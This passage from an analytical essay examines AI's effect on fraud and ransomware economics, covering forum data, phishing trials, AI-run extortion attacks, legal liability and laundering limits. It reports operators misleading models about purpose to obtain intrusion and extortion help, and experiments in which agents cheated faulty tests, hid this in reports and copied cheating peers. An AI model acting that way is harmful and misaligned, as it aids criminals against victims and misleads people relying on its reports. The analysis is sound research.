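Romance fraudsters described a similar problem. They thought some potential victims now talked to chatbots instead, and others had grown suspicious of anything that seemed automated. Some fraudsters went back to more personal conversations with fewer people, because they could charge more. These are the offenders' own explanations for their falling income, and the offenders may be blaming AI for losses that had other causes. But several groups with different schemes described the same saturation.

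### AI along the six stages of fraud

AI that saves labour at one stage of a fraud may do little at the next. Sundriyal and colleagues divided fraud into six stages and counted mentions of AI at each. An offender might start with tools for breaking into systems and stolen card details, then learn a method, obtain a forged identity, use it against a bank and launder the proceeds, although not every fraud includes every stage.

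| Stage | What members discuss | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Mentions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and infrastructure | 65,332 | 682 | 104 |
| Data acquisition | Stolen cards and personal data | 102,059 | 96 | 9 |
| Technique | Methods of fraud, including refund abuse | 171,290 | 286 | 17 |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 18 |
| Execution | Carrying out fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 5 |
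| Extraction | Laundering and cashing out | 11,231 | 5 | 4 |

Only 8 of the 1,102 AI mentions came from the last two stages. Those stages contain less than 5 per cent of the posts and comments, but they would still have had about 52 mentions if members mentioned AI equally often at every stage.

Even that comparison exaggerates the gap, because the hacking community mentions AI far more than any other. At the average rate of the other eight communities, the last two stages would have had about 24 mentions. They had eight, which is still well below that. The table also does not show a steady decline from the first stage to the last. People who discussed forged documents mentioned AI as often as people who discussed methods of fraud.

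The gap may reflect low usefulness or slow spread, but Sundriyal and colleagues also suggest that the people involved may not discuss their work on a semi-public forum. The timing fits slow spread, since the first mention in the execution stage came 18 months after ChatGPT's release and the first in the extraction stage came after 27 months. But with so few mentions, the exact dates could depend heavily on chance.

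Reluctance to talk openly is a better explanation at the execution stage than at the extraction stage. Posts about carrying out bank fraud typically get two comments, and many appear to be advertisements that lead to private messages. Posts about laundering typically get four comments, more than posts about any other stage. Sundriyal and colleagues therefore expect that if AI becomes useful for running these frauds, it will show up first in discussions of extraction.

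The counts also measure what people discuss rather than what they use. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a message to a money mule has no particular reason to mention it on Dread, but someone comparing programming tools can hardly avoid naming them.

### When silence means something

Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion before 2026 of using agents to run the logistics of cybercrime, and no market for such services. They argue that if agents had worked well, members would have begun selling tools and sharing guides, as they had with earlier technologies.

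The history of AI-written articles gives this argument some support. Discussion of them surged after ChatGPT's release and then declined steadily, which Hughes and colleagues interpret as a sign that members had learned what worked and no longer needed to ask. A decline in discussion can therefore mean success. But discussion of agents did not surge in this way before 2026.

The argument applies only to people who learn their trade on open forums, and professional fraudsters may not learn it there. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders from romance-baiting compounds about AI, and all 34 said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work. Staff used it to polish their writing, translate messages and draft replies from a victim's chat history. Hughes and colleagues say their forum data offer little direct insight into this kind of professional fraud. A large criminal industry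 had therefore made AI routine without leaving much trace on the forums Hughes and colleagues studied.

The insiders are not a random sample either. Many were trafficking survivors whom the researchers met through charities, so they describe operations that people managed to leave. But it is unlikely that all 34 would report daily use if it were rare in the compounds.

Even forums for vetted members give an incomplete picture. Dupont and colleagues note that some posters are undercover security analysts who must post to keep their access. Genuine offenders may share only common knowledge and keep the valuable parts to themselves. A method that reliably earns money is worth less once thousands of competitors have read about it, so forums probably underreport success more than failure.

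### How well AI does the talking

Conversation is the obvious job for AI to take over in romance baiting, because most of the staff work on it. Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long trial in which participants messaged two partners, a person and an AI agent, for at least 15 minutes each per day. Participants believed both partners were human. The human partners had six hours of training in fraudsters' tactics. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

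About ten people did so for the agent and four for the human. Participants also sent the agent at least 70 per cent of their messages. When the agent forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, participants accepted a simple excuse. But once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one.

The result is good evidence that an AI agent can build trust over a week, but weaker evidence that it is better at this than a criminal. The human partners were university recruits rather than experienced fraudsters. They recommended a puzzle game while the agent recommended a productivity tool, so some participants may simply have preferred the productivity tool. The researchers had also told everyone to keep talking, so the trial could not measure whether an agent would lose fewer targets in the first few messages, when real fraudsters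 lose many of theirs.

In interviews, insiders said the compounds had not already replaced their staff because trafficked workers still cost less than AI. Managers also kept the final stage for their most skilled people, because one mistake could waste weeks of work. Fewer than 35 per cent of the insiders described trials of greater automation, such as one worker using AI to talk to several victims at once.

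Both facts could change. Gressel and colleagues expect the price of AI to keep falling, and police raids make it riskier to hold hundreds of workers in one building, which could push gangs towards software. AI may matter sooner to a lone fraudster, who has no captive workforce and can hold more conversations only by working longer hours or paying somebody to help.

### From a click to a payment

Trials of AI-written phishing are larger than the romance-baiting trial, but they test a smaller part of the crime. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked a link. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, which may have made them more careful.

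Nobody in that trial received an email written by a person, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work but not how much AI adds. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a larger trial of 9,000 people at a university, in which AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside the university did as well as ones written by communications professionals.

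If AI writes as well as a professional, the offender doesn't have to pay one. But in a fraud that depends on long conversations, the first message is a small part of the work, so automating it raises output only slightly unless AI takes over the conversations too.

Ethics limits how realistic such trials can be. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* did not measure how well personalised messages worked on the people they targeted, and asked volunteers to judge example emails instead. Researchers also cannot take anyone's savings, so they count clicks, installed apps or stated intentions. A retired doctor of 85 who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial told them he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment. A trial that counted only whether he fell for that scam would have recorded a success, even though the criminal got no money.

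Trials also don't measure most of the risk of detection, although the survey by Francia and colleagues gives some indication of it. As the phishing emails became more personal, people who did not intend to click became less likely to say they would report the message and more likely to say they would delete it. If people behave this way at work, tailored phishing would give security teams fewer warnings as well as catching more victims. But an offender who sends far more messages also gives people far more chances to report one.

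### Lay-offs and the supply of skilled offenders

AI could also increase crime by putting skilled developers out of work. Hughes and colleagues think this may prove to be its most important effect on cybercrime, if the lay-offs push those developers into fraud.

Their evidence is mostly forum users' anxiety about losing work to AI. Forum discussion of AI and employment rose sharply in 2025. One web developer wrote that freelancing no longer provided a living because so many people were using AI to pass themselves off as professionals. But the people who posted these complaints were already on the forums, and nobody has yet shown that large numbers of people joined after losing lawful jobs to AI.

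Some people with professional experience already sell their skills to criminals. Dupont and colleagues found several developers who offered to build custom AI tools for illegal businesses and said they had done similar work for lawful companies. Sellers have reason to exaggerate their experience, and their posts do not show that any of them had been laid off.

In the economic model, a lay-off could make fraud more profitable than legal work. Suppose a programmer earns $8,000 a month and could make $4,000 from a month of fraud, with $1,200 in costs and an expected punishment of $1,000. Turning to fraud would leave the programmer $6,200 worse off. After a lay-off, if the only other work available pays $1,500, fraud would leave the programmer $300 better off. A programmer who would break the law only for a gain of at least $500 would still refuse. But an unemployed person may have less to lose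 from an arrest. If that lowers the expected punishment to $600, the gain rises to $700 and the same programmer might accept.

The claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of Hughes and colleagues' argument. If technical skill matters only marginally to cybercrime, a larger supply of programmers should not increase it much. But skilled people may get the most out of AI, so each of them could now do more harm than a programmer could a few years ago. People who have worked in lawful companies may also know how to organise a business, which Hughes and colleagues consider more valuable to criminals than coding.

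Low pay would discourage some of them. A programmer who turned to the forums after losing a job in mid-2026 would have found many others already there, also using AI and complaining about falling prices.

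## Whether an offender still needs other people

Most profitable crimes take several people, and criminals are hard to work with. A laid-off programmer who turns to fraud, for example, may write excellent software but not know where to find a mule account or whom to trust with a share of the money. An AI agent that did a partner's work could spare an offender much of that difficulty.

### What partners cost

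The economist Peter Reuter studied illegal bookmaking, lotteries and loansharking in New York for the book *Disorganized Crime* (1983). He found mostly small businesses, not the large Mafia monopolies that many people had assumed, and argued that illegality kept the businesses small. A criminal boss cannot sue a partner who breaks an agreement, and the police may seize whatever the business owns. Employees are especially dangerous because they can testify, so the boss hires few of them and tells each one as little as possible.

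The risk that someone informs grows quickly with the number of accomplices. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of informing on the offender in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one informs is then 5 per cent with one accomplice, 19 per cent with four and 37 per cent with nine. The offender in the earlier worked example would pay $50,000 to avoid the sentence, so if informing always led to a conviction, nine accomplices would add about $18,500 a year to the expected punishment.

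Real accomplices affect each other's decisions. One arrest often leads to several, because a suspect can earn a lighter sentence by being the first to talk. In June 2011 the FBI arrested Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking group LulzSec. He kept working with the other members for months while helping the FBI identify them.

Finding partners is also hard. In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta explained that offenders cannot advertise openly because the person who answers may be a police officer. They look for signs that an officer would find hard to fake, such as years in prison or a willingness to commit a crime in front of witnesses. Some partners also exchange compromising information so that each could ruin the other.

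Jonathan Lusthaus, who interviewed police, security professionals and former offenders for *Industry of Anonymity* (2018), found that anonymity makes it even harder for criminals to trust each other. An online seller who cheats a customer can return the next day under another name. To reduce this risk, forums use reputation scores and middlemen who hold the payment until both sides are satisfied. Many cybercriminals prefer to work with people they know in person.

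An AI agent takes no share of the proceeds, cannot run off with them and has no prison sentence to bargain down.

### Four attacks and who did what

Four accounts of recent extortion attacks distinguish what people did from what AI did. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a data-theft campaign that the company had recently stopped. Clark's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) describes an attack on an organisation's databases. The other two accounts appeared in early November 2026. Markovic's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) covers a gang known as Aur0ra. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* covers an intrusion at British schools by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group (a criminal who uses the group's software).

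| Attack | Who reported it, and what they sell | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, August 2025 | Anthropic, which sells the AI model used | Set the goals, supplied preferred methods and misled the model about the purpose | Broke into networks, chose what to steal, set and wrote the demands |
| JadePuffer, July 2026 | Clark of Sysdig, which sells cloud security | Set up the agent and probably supplied a password | Searched the systems, locked or deleted data, wrote the demand |
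| Aur0ra, November 2026 | Markovic, from research by Sophos, which sells security software and services | Broke in, gave the agents logins and targets, released the ransomware | Explored the networks, collected passwords and took control of some networks |
| 3AM, November 2026 | Baciu of Bitdefender, which sells security software | Apparently chose each task | Apparently corrected and retried commands that failed |

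In all four cases AI worked mainly inside the victim's network, a job for which gangs have usually needed a skilled intruder.

The 2025 campaign comes closest to one person doing without a gang. It affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, with demands from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Claude analysed stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay. Anthropic concluded that a single operator could now have the impact of an entire criminal team. Schneier (*Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, 2025) called the case scary and a significant improvement on what was possible a few years earlier.

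According to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that a "sophisticated actor" could now do alone what might have taken a team of such people. The case is therefore better evidence that AI can replace a skilled criminal's colleagues than that it can let a beginner do the work of a gang. One person threatened 17 organisations, but Anthropic published no figure for what the victims paid, so the offender may not have made a living from it.

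A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in Claude appearing powerful, but Anthropic could also see what the offender had asked the model to do.

The strongest claim that an attack needed no human operator concerns JadePuffer. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reported an entire attack with "no human at the keyboard". The evidence for that is good. Clark counted more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining their purpose. In one sequence, the agent went from a failed login to a working correction in 31 seconds, much less time than a person would have needed.

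Even with nobody at the keyboard, somebody had to set up the agent, give it a purpose and obtain the computing power to run it. The agent entered its main target with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it find, so a person may have stolen or bought the password beforehand. Sysdig also could not see the agent's instructions, so the extent of people's role in the preparation has to be inferred, though they almost certainly did some of it.

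The agent also made the mistake of locking 1,342 configuration records with a key that it displayed once and never saved, so nobody could have restored them even if the victim had paid. The payment address in the ransom note matches an example in Bitcoin's technical documentation. It belongs to a working account, but Clark could not tell whether the offender controlled it or the model had reproduced it from its training data. If the model had reproduced it, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. A human accomplice expecting a share of the ransom would have had good reason to check both the key and the address.

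The Aur0ra gang used people for the break-in and the release of the ransomware, and agents for the work in between. The agents gained control of several networks, and the gang later named three of the victims on the site where it threatens to publish stolen data. The gang still worked with partners, and Sophos believes it gave them similar AI tools. Such tools would make the existing members of a criminal network more productive without making them unnecessary.

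The 3AM attacker also depended on other criminals, since an affiliate needs someone to supply the ransomware. The evidence that the attacker used AI is weaker in this case. Baciu noticed that after each of nine failures the attacker tried again within 40 to 101 seconds, whether the change was tiny or a complete rewrite, but took minutes to move to a new task. Baciu interprets this as a person choosing the tasks and a model handling the retries. Bitdefender never saw the model and could not rule out a person copying text back and forth.

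The list also includes only attacks that investigators discovered, and they recognised the AI partly by its careless habits. An offender whose agent saved the key and left no comments would be less likely to appear in it.

Agents leave records that can expose an offender, much as an informer can. Sophos recovered files from the Aur0ra gang's AI coding tool, including instructions to the agents and typing slips that suggest the operators speak Russian. Two other security companies studied the gang, apparently from a single directory of files that it had left exposed. In the earlier calculation, an offender with nine accomplices had a 37 per cent chance of being betrayed each year. Replacing them all with agents would make the offender no safer if the agents' records carried the same chance of exposure.

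### Tasks that need a body or a name

Some parts of a crime need a person, however capable the software is. An AI agent cannot pick up a parcel, and a bank will not open an account in its name. Anthropic found North Korean operatives using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies and earn money for their government. They seemed unable to do basic technical work or write professional messages without it. AI had replaced years of training, but somebody still had to supply an identity because the employers believed they were hiring a person.

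Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an AI agent with access to a payment card and an account on a freelance platform such as Fiverr or Upwork could recruit, instruct and pay human helpers. A site called RentAHuman already lets agents advertise jobs. One advertisement in February 2026 asked for somebody to bring a cold Pepsi to a man named David outside a club in Barcelona. Some users call the site a scam, and Krook cites it to show that such hiring is possible, not as evidence of crime.

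An offender's helpers might not know that they were taking part in a crime. An AI agent planning a bank robbery could ask one person to rent a van and another to drive it to an address, and both jobs would look ordinary. Reuter observed that criminal bosses have long told their employees as little as possible, but an agent could divide the work more finely and would never need to meet anyone.

English law calls such a helper an innocent agent, which means a person who does not know that someone else is using them to commit a crime. In *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century case that Krook cites, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder although he had not given the child the apple himself. The wife was innocent because she did not know about the poison.

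Hiring strangers brings back some of the problems of relying on accomplices. If each of five helpers does the job properly 90 per cent of the time, all five do so only 59 per cent of the time. A helper can also become suspicious and call the police. The helper would know little about the plan but could hand over the messages, and the platform would have a record of the payment. The arrangement works best for errands that nobody would question. If the helper has to lie to a bank or carry something obviously illegal, the agent would need a willing criminal, who is hard to find and trust.

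### Who is responsible when an agent recruits

A crime normally requires both a guilty act and a guilty mind. The law does not treat software as having a mind, so Krook asks who could be convicted if software carries out the act.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user sets a lawful goal, and the agent commits a crime to reach it | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on what the helper knew |
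| Nobody can identify the user | Out of reach | Unlikely to be liable | Depends on what the helper knew |
| The user instructs a team of agents, which hire people | Liable if the user intended a crime | Very unlikely to be liable | Depends on what the helper knew |

Krook illustrates the first scenario with a user who asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has founded a pyramid scheme. If the user is anonymous, the helper may be the only person the police can find, so the police have a strong reason to prosecute somebody who knew very little. Deliberately avoiding the truth may not protect a helper, since a court can treat wilful ignorance as a guilty mind.

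The full analysis adds a user who deliberately directs an agent to commit a crime, and a group of users who share control. Krook considers the user, the agent, the developer and the helper in each of the five scenarios. Liability is clear in only one of the 20 resulting cases. In ten it depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the other nine there is no liability.

That count makes the gap look wider than it is for AI-enabled crime. Five of the nine outcomes without liability concern the agent itself, and few people would feel that justice had failed because a court could not jail a program. The one clear outcome is that a user who intended the crime is liable, which is the ordinary case. The police still have to find that user and prove what they asked for.

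Intent becomes harder to prove when an agent exceeds its instructions. If someone told an agent to extort money from a company and it destroyed the company's databases, as JadePuffer did, they might deny having wanted that. Krook, citing a 1985 ruling, says that the user would be liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. But the UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence of intent, so in England an offender has more room to blame the agent than Krook suggests.

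Since the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person in England who intentionally assists a crime can be guilty even if nobody goes on to commit it. Krook understates this liability by writing that helpers generally escape it if the main crime never happens.

Krook would make users and helpers strictly liable for commonly known risks, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. This would make people more careful about odd jobs from strangers, and unwitting helpers would therefore be harder to recruit. It would also punish some people whom the rule on innocent agents protects. Krook would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, but rejects punishing the AI because a user could simply open a new chat.

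### Whether an agent behaves like an accomplice

Human accomplices cheat, respond to pressure, copy one another and fear arrest. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) asks whether theories of crime designed for people can explain what AI agents do, especially when they deal with each other. Three experimental studies from autumn 2026 tested such theories. None gave an agent a criminal employer, so the studies show how agents treat rules and one another, but not how loyal agents would be to an offender.

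Ozer and Nti tested whether agents cheat the person who gives them work. They set 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five automatic tests. One test contradicted the specification, so a program that followed the specification could not pass all five. Agents built on five models attempted every task with no pressure, after repeated failure and criticism, or under threat of shutdown. Half the attempts included a warning that a human auditor would review every change to the files.

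In the 600 attempts, two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent, usually by writing a program that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected. Pressure increased cheating and the auditor reduced it, but neither effect was statistically significant after correcting for testing several hypotheses. The warning's effect varied greatly. In a later extension, cheating by Kimi K3 fell from 95 to 43 per cent with the warning, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time with or without it.

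An offender would have reason to doubt the agents' reports. When agents cheated, they recognised the conflict in their reasoning 97 per cent of the time, but explained it clearly in only 30 per cent of their reports. An offender who relied on such a report could wrongly believe that a step had succeeded.

This kind of cheating is much easier to stop than cheating by a human partner, since a thief who steals from other thieves is unlikely to stop because someone clarifies the rules. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, no agent cheated in 280 attempts.

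*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) used the same tasks to study how companions influence behavior. Criminologists have struggled to measure this in people because people choose their own friends. The researchers randomly assigned teammates to 420 teams, each with three agents of the same model and a fourth member whose messages they had scripted. The fourth member either admitted to cheating and called it normal, said it had honestly reported the faulty test, or stayed silent.

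| Model | Cheated with a silent teammate | Cheated with an honest teammate | Cheated with a cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| All models | 63% | 56% | 66% |

Most of the overall effect came from DeepSeek. The GPT-5.6 agents could not be influenced because they finished without reading the message. Agents that cheated were also more likely to describe cheating as normal if the teammate had said so: 13.7 per cent did, compared with 3.4 per cent when the teammate was silent. One wrote that it was following "the team norm".

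Some agents reported their teammate's cheating to the user. The two Claude models mentioned it in 87 to 97 per cent of their final reports, and the other models in no more than 20 per cent. In a criminal operation the user is the offender, so an agent that reported on other agents would help the offender control them. The experiment gives no reason to expect that it would call the police.

Friends also encourage people to offend. Ozer and colleagues cite the criminologist Mark Warr's finding that young people commit most delinquent acts in company, and that friends provide permission as well as opportunity. A chatbot can also encourage someone to offend. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his AI companion, a chatbot, that he was an assassin, and it replied, "I'm impressed." When he said that he meant to kill the Queen, it called the idea very wise. The police caught him with a crossbow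 in the grounds of Windsor Castle. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he committed the crime. Chail had a mental illness and already intended the attack, so the case cannot show how a chatbot would affect most people.

Agents may differ from people most in how they respond to punishment. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, built a simulated town in which ten agents could work, vote, steal, fight and burn down buildings. In some runs the software blocked every crime, while in others it allowed crimes but let agents report them and have the offender punished.

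Blocking worked in every run, as it was bound to. In one study of punishment, 92 per cent of reports were proved with a shared record of every action, compared with 42 per cent when proof depended on witnesses. There were also fewer crimes with the record, 118 rather than 154. But punished agents typically offended again within one hour of simulated time, and they also attacked the agents that had reported them.

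One agent, Anchor, committed 86 per cent of the crimes in that study and received 54 of the 57 punishments. Its instructions told it to provoke conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report as further conflict. The result may therefore be better evidence of how agents follow instructions than of whether they fear punishment. The study used only one model, from xAI's Grok family, and its authors had helped design the record-keeping system they were testing.

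If real agents behave similarly, an offender's AI partner will not back out for fear of prison, so the threat of prison can deter only the person giving the instructions. That person can still weigh the chance of arrest, but may take it less seriously without a frightened accomplice around.

### A partner that can refuse

Unlike tools such as lock picks, models can refuse to take part in a crime. So can human partners, and an offender who asks the wrong person may end up talking to the police. Asking a model again is much less risky. If it refuses nine requests in ten, roughly as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's tests, and each answer is independent, an offender who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting help at least once. However, repeated requests give the company more opportunities to notice.

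Refusal also depends on the model recognising the crime. In both the 2025 campaign and the Aur0ra attacks, the operators gave the models a false purpose for the work, which put them in much the same position as the stranger who agrees to drive a van. Dividing a crime into innocent-looking tasks can hide it from software as well as from people, although a model with access to the whole operation is more likely to detect a pattern than a helper who sees one errand.

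Models sometimes help even when the user's violent purpose is plain. Krook cites tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, in which researchers posed as people planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots tested helped them in more than half of their responses.

A model's answers about what it would refuse are a poor guide to what it will do as an agent. Ozer and Nti gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 written dilemmas about taking improper shortcuts at work, and it never chose the shortcut, but it then cheated in 86 per cent of the programming tasks. Cheating on a faulty test is very different from extortion, but the gap between the model's answers and its actions is a reason to test refusals by giving an agent tools and a task, as well as asking it questions.

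A model's refusal also does less to stop an offender who can turn to another model. The Aur0ra gang at first used Anthropic's models almost exclusively, then added models from xAI, Moonshot and the coding company Cursor. Sophos thinks the change may reflect the gang's move from building tools to breaking into networks. Refusals could also have contributed, as could price or performance. Whatever the reason, the gang could change suppliers without winning a new partner's trust.

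## Whether getting and keeping the money remains the hard part

An offender who has stolen a password or talked somebody into paying still has to get the money and keep it. The bank may stop the transfer, an extortion victim may refuse to pay, or the police may freeze the account before anyone empties it. If these obstacles are what limit criminals' income, AI could make the earlier steps far more productive without making criminals much richer.

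### Why stolen passwords were so cheap

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, made this argument about theft from American bank accounts. The Federal Reserve's Regulation E limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50, and most banks refund the whole amount. If anyone with a password could move money untraceably and irreversibly, a dishonest customer could send her savings to a secret account of her own, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not offer refunds if this were easy, so they must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

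A thief gets round this by having a money mule forward the stolen money through a service that does not allow reversals. The mule often believes the job is genuine. In the paper's example, the thief moves $9,000 out of a victim's account and the mule keeps 10 per cent.

| | Before the bank discovers the theft | After the bank refunds the victim and reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
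| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has in effect robbed the mule. If the mule cannot repay the money, one of the banks bears the loss.

Mules were much scarcer than passwords. The journalist Brian Krebs interviewed more than 150 mules and found that most handled a single transfer of just under $10,000. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year, and the thieves would have needed roughly as many mules to use them all. *Phishing and Money Mules*, an earlier paper by Florêncio and Herley, called recruiting mules the true bottleneck in online fraud.

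The prices of stolen bank logins also suggested that getting the money out was still hard. Sellers asked at most 5 per cent of the account balance, and no thief would give up the other 95 per cent if emptying the account were easy. But these were only asking prices, nobody had published a record of an actual sale, and many of the logins may have been fake.

Intruders sell ransomware gangs access to company networks, and the price of that access has similarly fallen more recently, from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The firm that collected the prices attributed the drop to an oversupply of cheap access that is hard to use. AI that produces more break-ins would add to that oversupply.

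Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from organisations, in which criminals took $5 million. Banks also blocked or reversed about $4 million of that, though five reported cases may not be typical.

An AI agent could make a thousand small transfers as easily as one large one, but splitting a theft this way would not help the thief much. A thief who takes $10,000 in $10 transfers has at least an even chance of going unnoticed only if the risk of detection on each transfer is below 0.07 per cent.

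### A group with more victims than mules

Imagine a group that can deceive victims out of $1 million a month but can launder only $400,000. Its laundering capacity is

number of accounts × transfers before the bank freezes each account × average transfer,

which in this case is 20 × 4 × $5,000. Banks stop or reverse the other $600,000. The mules take 10 per cent of what gets through, so the group keeps $360,000.

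AI then triples what the group can persuade victims to send to $3 million, but the group still launders only $400,000. Rival groups have the same software and the same surplus of victims, so they start to outbid one another for mules.

| Situation | Victims would send | Group can launder | Mules' share | Group keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1 million | $400,000 | 10% | $360,000 |
| AI triples successful deception | $3 million | $400,000 | 10% | $360,000 |
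| Groups compete for mules | $3 million | $400,000 | 30% | $280,000 |
| Higher pay doubles the number of accounts | $3 million | $800,000 | 30% | $560,000 |
| Laundering keeps up with deception | $3 million | $3 million | 10% | $2.7 million |

In the third row, AI leaves the group with less money than before, and the mules gain the difference. But higher pay also attracts more mules, which partly eases the shortage of accounts. The result depends on how many more people would lend an account for 30 per cent than for 10. If the number of accounts rose by only a tenth, the group would keep $308,000, still less than before AI.

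AI could also raise laundering capacity directly. If it helped the group find victims who could send $9,000 each instead of $5,000, capacity would rise to $720,000 without any new accounts. Recruiting mules also takes persuasion, usually through a fake job offer, so an AI agent that can win a stranger's trust in a week might be good at it.

Criminals could use forged identities to open more accounts. When Florêncio and Herley were writing, opening an American bank account meant showing identification in person, usually in front of a camera. Many banks now open accounts online. Hughes and colleagues found forum members discussing deepfaked pictures and video as a way to pass identity checks, but the practical use the researchers describe was for fake social media profiles, not bank accounts. AI hardly came up in the laundering discussions that Sundriyal and colleagues studied. So far, the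 evidence that AI helps offenders find and deceive victims is much better than the evidence that it helps them move the money.

Banks can reduce how much the group can launder by freezing accounts sooner. If they froze each account after two transfers instead of four, the group could launder only $200,000, however persuasive its software was.

### When the victim sends the money

The argument about passwords applies only to transfers that the customer did not authorise. In romance and investment frauds the victims make the payment themselves, so banks have more trouble recognising the fraud and, in many countries, are not required to refund the money.

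Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into sending money to another British account, up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money pays half. This gives banks a direct financial reason to find mules' accounts. They can also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual while they investigate. The delay gives the victim's relatives time to intervene, and criminals can't shorten it by using AI to work faster.

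Refunding victims does not recover money from the offender if a money mule has already forwarded it. Refunds reduce fraud only if they lead banks to stop more payments, and they do not cover cryptocurrency that the victim sends abroad.

### Cryptocurrency and laundering for hire

A mule turned a payment the bank could trace and reverse into one it could neither trace nor reverse. Nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment either, so a fraudster who persuades a victim to buy and send bitcoin needs no mule for that step. But the payment remains visible on a public ledger, and the offender still has to turn the coins into ordinary money without being identified.

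Criminals can now hire specialists to launder their money. Chainalysis, a company that sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, estimates that criminals laundered about $82 billion through cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. It attributes $16.1 billion of the 2025 total to Chinese-language laundering networks. These networks advertise on Telegram and use "guarantee" platforms, which hold the customer's money in escrow so that customers have less need to trust the launderer. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that the networks grew from a handful of active cryptocurrency wallets to nearly 1,800 within a few years.

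At that rate, the networks could handle a month's $3 million from the worked example in less than two hours. This is the best evidence that cashing out can grow along with crime. Much of the growth in cashing out came before AI agents could do useful work, so its causes have little to do with AI.

However, the estimates measure only the money that moved, so they don't show how much more the networks could have moved. They also cover the proceeds of many kinds of crime, including drug dealing, and they differ widely. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory* quotes Chainalysis's figure for the Chinese networks alongside one from a rival company, TRM, which found that the networks had processed more than $100 billion.

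These services haven't made mules obsolete either. According to a Chainalysis analysis published by Asia Times, some of the networks rely on large numbers of mules to get access to mainstream cryptocurrency exchanges. When a victim pays by bank transfer, someone still has to receive the money and convert it. A fraudster who hires a network passes that problem to a specialist, who may handle it better but will charge for it.

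Laundering can work even on a very large scale. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Investigators could follow most of the money, yet two months later Bybit's chief executive reported that less than 4 per cent had been frozen. Hackers working for a state can spend years laundering one theft without fear of arrest at home, so their success is weak evidence of what an ordinary fraudster could manage.

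Authorities can also seize stolen cryptocurrency years after it was taken. In October 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had taken control of about $15 billion in bitcoin, which it linked to forced-labour scam compounds in Cambodia. That is almost as much as Chainalysis estimates the Chinese-language networks laundered in all of 2025. The people who ran the compounds had worked out how to deceive victims at scale, but they still lost this money.

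### Ransoms that victims refuse to pay

Getting victims to pay, rather than laundering the money, is probably what limits ransomware gangs. The Record reports that Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransom payments in 2025, only 1 per cent of the company's estimate for all laundering through cryptocurrency.

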